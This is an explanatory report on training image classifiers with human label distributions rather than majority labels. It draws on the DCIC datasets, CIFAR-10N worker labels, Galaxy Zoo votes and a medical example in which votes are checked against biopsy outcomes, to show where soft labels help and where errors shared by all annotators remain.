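Schmarje and colleagues assembled ten datasets, known as the DCIC suite, which include eight sets of real pictures besides CIFAR-10H. The two smallest of these eight are QualityMRI, with about 300 pictures, and Benthic, with about 4,900.

In *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026) trained networks on all eight, once with human label distributions and once with majority labels. They started from a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet. They mainly study how to test methods that estimate a network's epistemic uncertainty. To do this, they split the network's loss into two parts. With cross-entropy, these are the entropy of the votes and the KL divergence, which they call *regret*.

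The accuracies below come from a side experiment with randomly chosen training pictures. They are measured against majority labels and averaged over eight training sets of 1,000 to 4,500 pictures (500 to 2,250 for Benthic). The last two columns come from networks trained on the full training sets.

| Dataset | Accuracy, majority label | Accuracy, distribution | KL share of loss, majority label | KL share of loss, distribution |
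|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benthic | 65.3% | 69.3% | 71% | 62% |
| MiceBone | 77.1% | 80.9% | 55% | 37% |
| Pig | 51.0% | 56.8% | 44% | 34% |
| Plankton | 87.2% | 90.2% | 67% | 54% |
| QualityMRI | not tested | not tested | 48% | 5% |
| Treeversity#1 | 77.2% | 81.1% | 65% | 56% |
| Treeversity#6 | 76.2% | 78.3% | 59% | 23% |
| Turkey | 81.7% | 85.3% | 65% | 52% |

Training on human label distributions raised accuracy by two to six points on all seven datasets tested. These gains were larger than those on CIFAR-10H or FER+, and they occurred with pretrained networks, for which the gain on CIFAR-10H seemed to vanish. Pretraining alone therefore doesn't eliminate the accuracy gain from soft labels.

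The most likely reason for the larger gain is that majority labels are less reliable when they come from fewer or more divided votes, as on LabelMe. Paplhám and colleagues also broke every tie in favor of the class listed first, which makes some majority labels arbitrary. They didn't include label smoothing for comparison, so part of the gain could come from the softness of the labels alone.

The network's predictions matched the votes more closely on all eight datasets. The entropy of the votes doesn't depend on which labels the network trains on, so the shares imply that the KL divergence fell by roughly 30% on Treeversity#1 and 80% on Treeversity#6.

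This also changes what a high loss means. If people split evenly between cat and dog on a picture and the network predicts that split, its cross-entropy is 0.69, all of which is the entropy of the human labels. If everyone chooses cat and the network gives cat only 55%, the cross-entropy is lower, at 0.60, but it comes entirely from the network's error. Among networks trained on majority labels, the pictures with the highest loss were nearly always those with the highest KL divergence (a median rank correlation of 0.95 over the five datasets with the most stable results). Training on distributions lowered the correlation to 0.76, because more of the remaining loss came from pictures that people dispute.

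Paplhám and colleagues found that adding the most disputed pictures to the training set first usually gave lower accuracy than adding pictures at random. On Benthic, accuracy fell from 65.3% to 58.1% with majority labels and from 69.3% to 62.6% with label distributions. This counts against collecting labels for the most disputed pictures first. Those pictures may benefit from more votes each, but a training set also needs plenty of clear ones.

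### Three labels on every CIFAR-10 training picture

In *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited*, Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2022) introduced CIFAR-10N. They collected three labels for each of the 50,000 training images, paying annotators a base rate of three cents per ten images. They wanted realistic mistakes for testing methods that handle wrong labels, so they treated the original label as correct and any different label as noise.

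The labels come in several versions. One uses the majority label from three workers, which lowers the error rate from about 18% for a single worker to 9%. A deliberately bad version uses a wrong label wherever any of the three workers gave one, so it is wrong for 40.2% of pictures.

All three workers agreed on 60.3% of pictures. The bad version is right only when all three workers are, so they were all right on 59.8%. On the remaining 0.5%, or about 240 pictures, all three independently chose the same class, but it differed from the original label. Those pictures are good candidates for errors in the original labels or for mistakes that people share.

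Most of the other disagreement probably reflects the workers more than the pictures. If mistakes fell on pictures at random, all three workers would be right 56% of the time, close to the actual 59.8%. In CIFAR-10H, by contrast, unanimous pictures are about five times as common as they would be if dissent were random. Wei and colleagues rejected only workers whose answers followed a regular pattern and didn't check anyone against known answers.

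Three such labels are therefore weak evidence of whether a particular picture is ambiguous. If one label in ten is a mistake, 27% of clear pictures will get at least one wrong label. If 30% of people would sincerely choose something other than the most common label, all three workers will still choose the most common one about a third of the time.

The labels are much more informative when pooled over thousands of pictures. They show that workers often mix up trucks and automobiles. Compared with the original labels, workers also choose automobile over truck, and horse over deer, more often. The pooled labels are enough to build class-average soft labels for the whole training set.

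### Errors that everyone shares

Collecting more votes averages out random mistakes, but not mistakes that most people make. Votes on a galaxy can sometimes be checked against images from a better telescope, while votes on a facial expression in an anonymous photo can usually be checked only against other people's impressions.

Walmsley and colleagues compared votes on 33,124 galaxies that volunteers had classified in both older and deeper images. Among galaxies the volunteers had disagreed about, the share who saw features rose by a median of 13 percentage points with the deeper images. The volunteers had described the older images correctly, but those images were too faint to show all the spiral arms and bars. More votes on the older images would only have measured the same underestimate more precisely, and a network trained to match those votes would learn to miss faint features too.

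The wording of a question can also cause a shared error. Experts had identified bars in 220 of the galaxies. When volunteers could answer only "yes" or "no", a majority saw a bar in 120 of them (55%). When they could choose between a strong bar, a weak bar and none, the number rose to 184 (84%).

The full distribution is still better than the majority label here. Earlier Galaxy Zoo studies found that when 20% to 50% of volunteers saw a bar, experts usually identified a weak one. The majority label for these galaxies is "no bar", while a soft label of 0.35 preserves a sign of the weak bar. But someone has to compare the votes with expert classifications to learn that 0.35 means "weak bar" rather than "probably no bar".

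Scoring a network against the votes can't detect this kind of problem. Paplhám and colleagues also used APPA-REAL, a set of about 7,600 faces whose ages people guessed. If everyone takes a 50-year-old for 40, a network that copies their guesses has zero regret, although a birth certificate would prove it wrong. (Training on the distribution hardly mattered for this dataset, lowering regret from 37% to 35% of the loss. The loss was the error in years, for which the best guess is the median vote, and the single label was already that median.)

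The same risk matters most in medicine, where several experts may read one scan and a biopsy may later confirm the diagnosis. A limited search found no study from 2025 or 2026 that trains an image classifier on the distribution of several readers' diagnoses and checks its predictions against such an outcome. QualityMRI is the closest of the datasets here, but its labels describe scan quality, which a biopsy can't confirm, and each test set has only about 60 images.

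Suppose one in five radiologists suspects cancer on each of 100 similar scans, and biopsies find it in 40 of them. A network that matches the radiologists perfectly predicts a 20% risk, half the real figure. Asking fifty radiologists instead of five would make the 20% estimate more precise but wouldn't correct this error. Training on the biopsy results would move the network's prediction towards 40%, even though each result is a hard label.

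Doctors don't usually biopsy scans that look harmless, so many of the scans that readers agree on have no biopsy label. Readers' votes could label those scans, and the biopsied scans could be used to check whether a 20% vote corresponds to a 20% risk.
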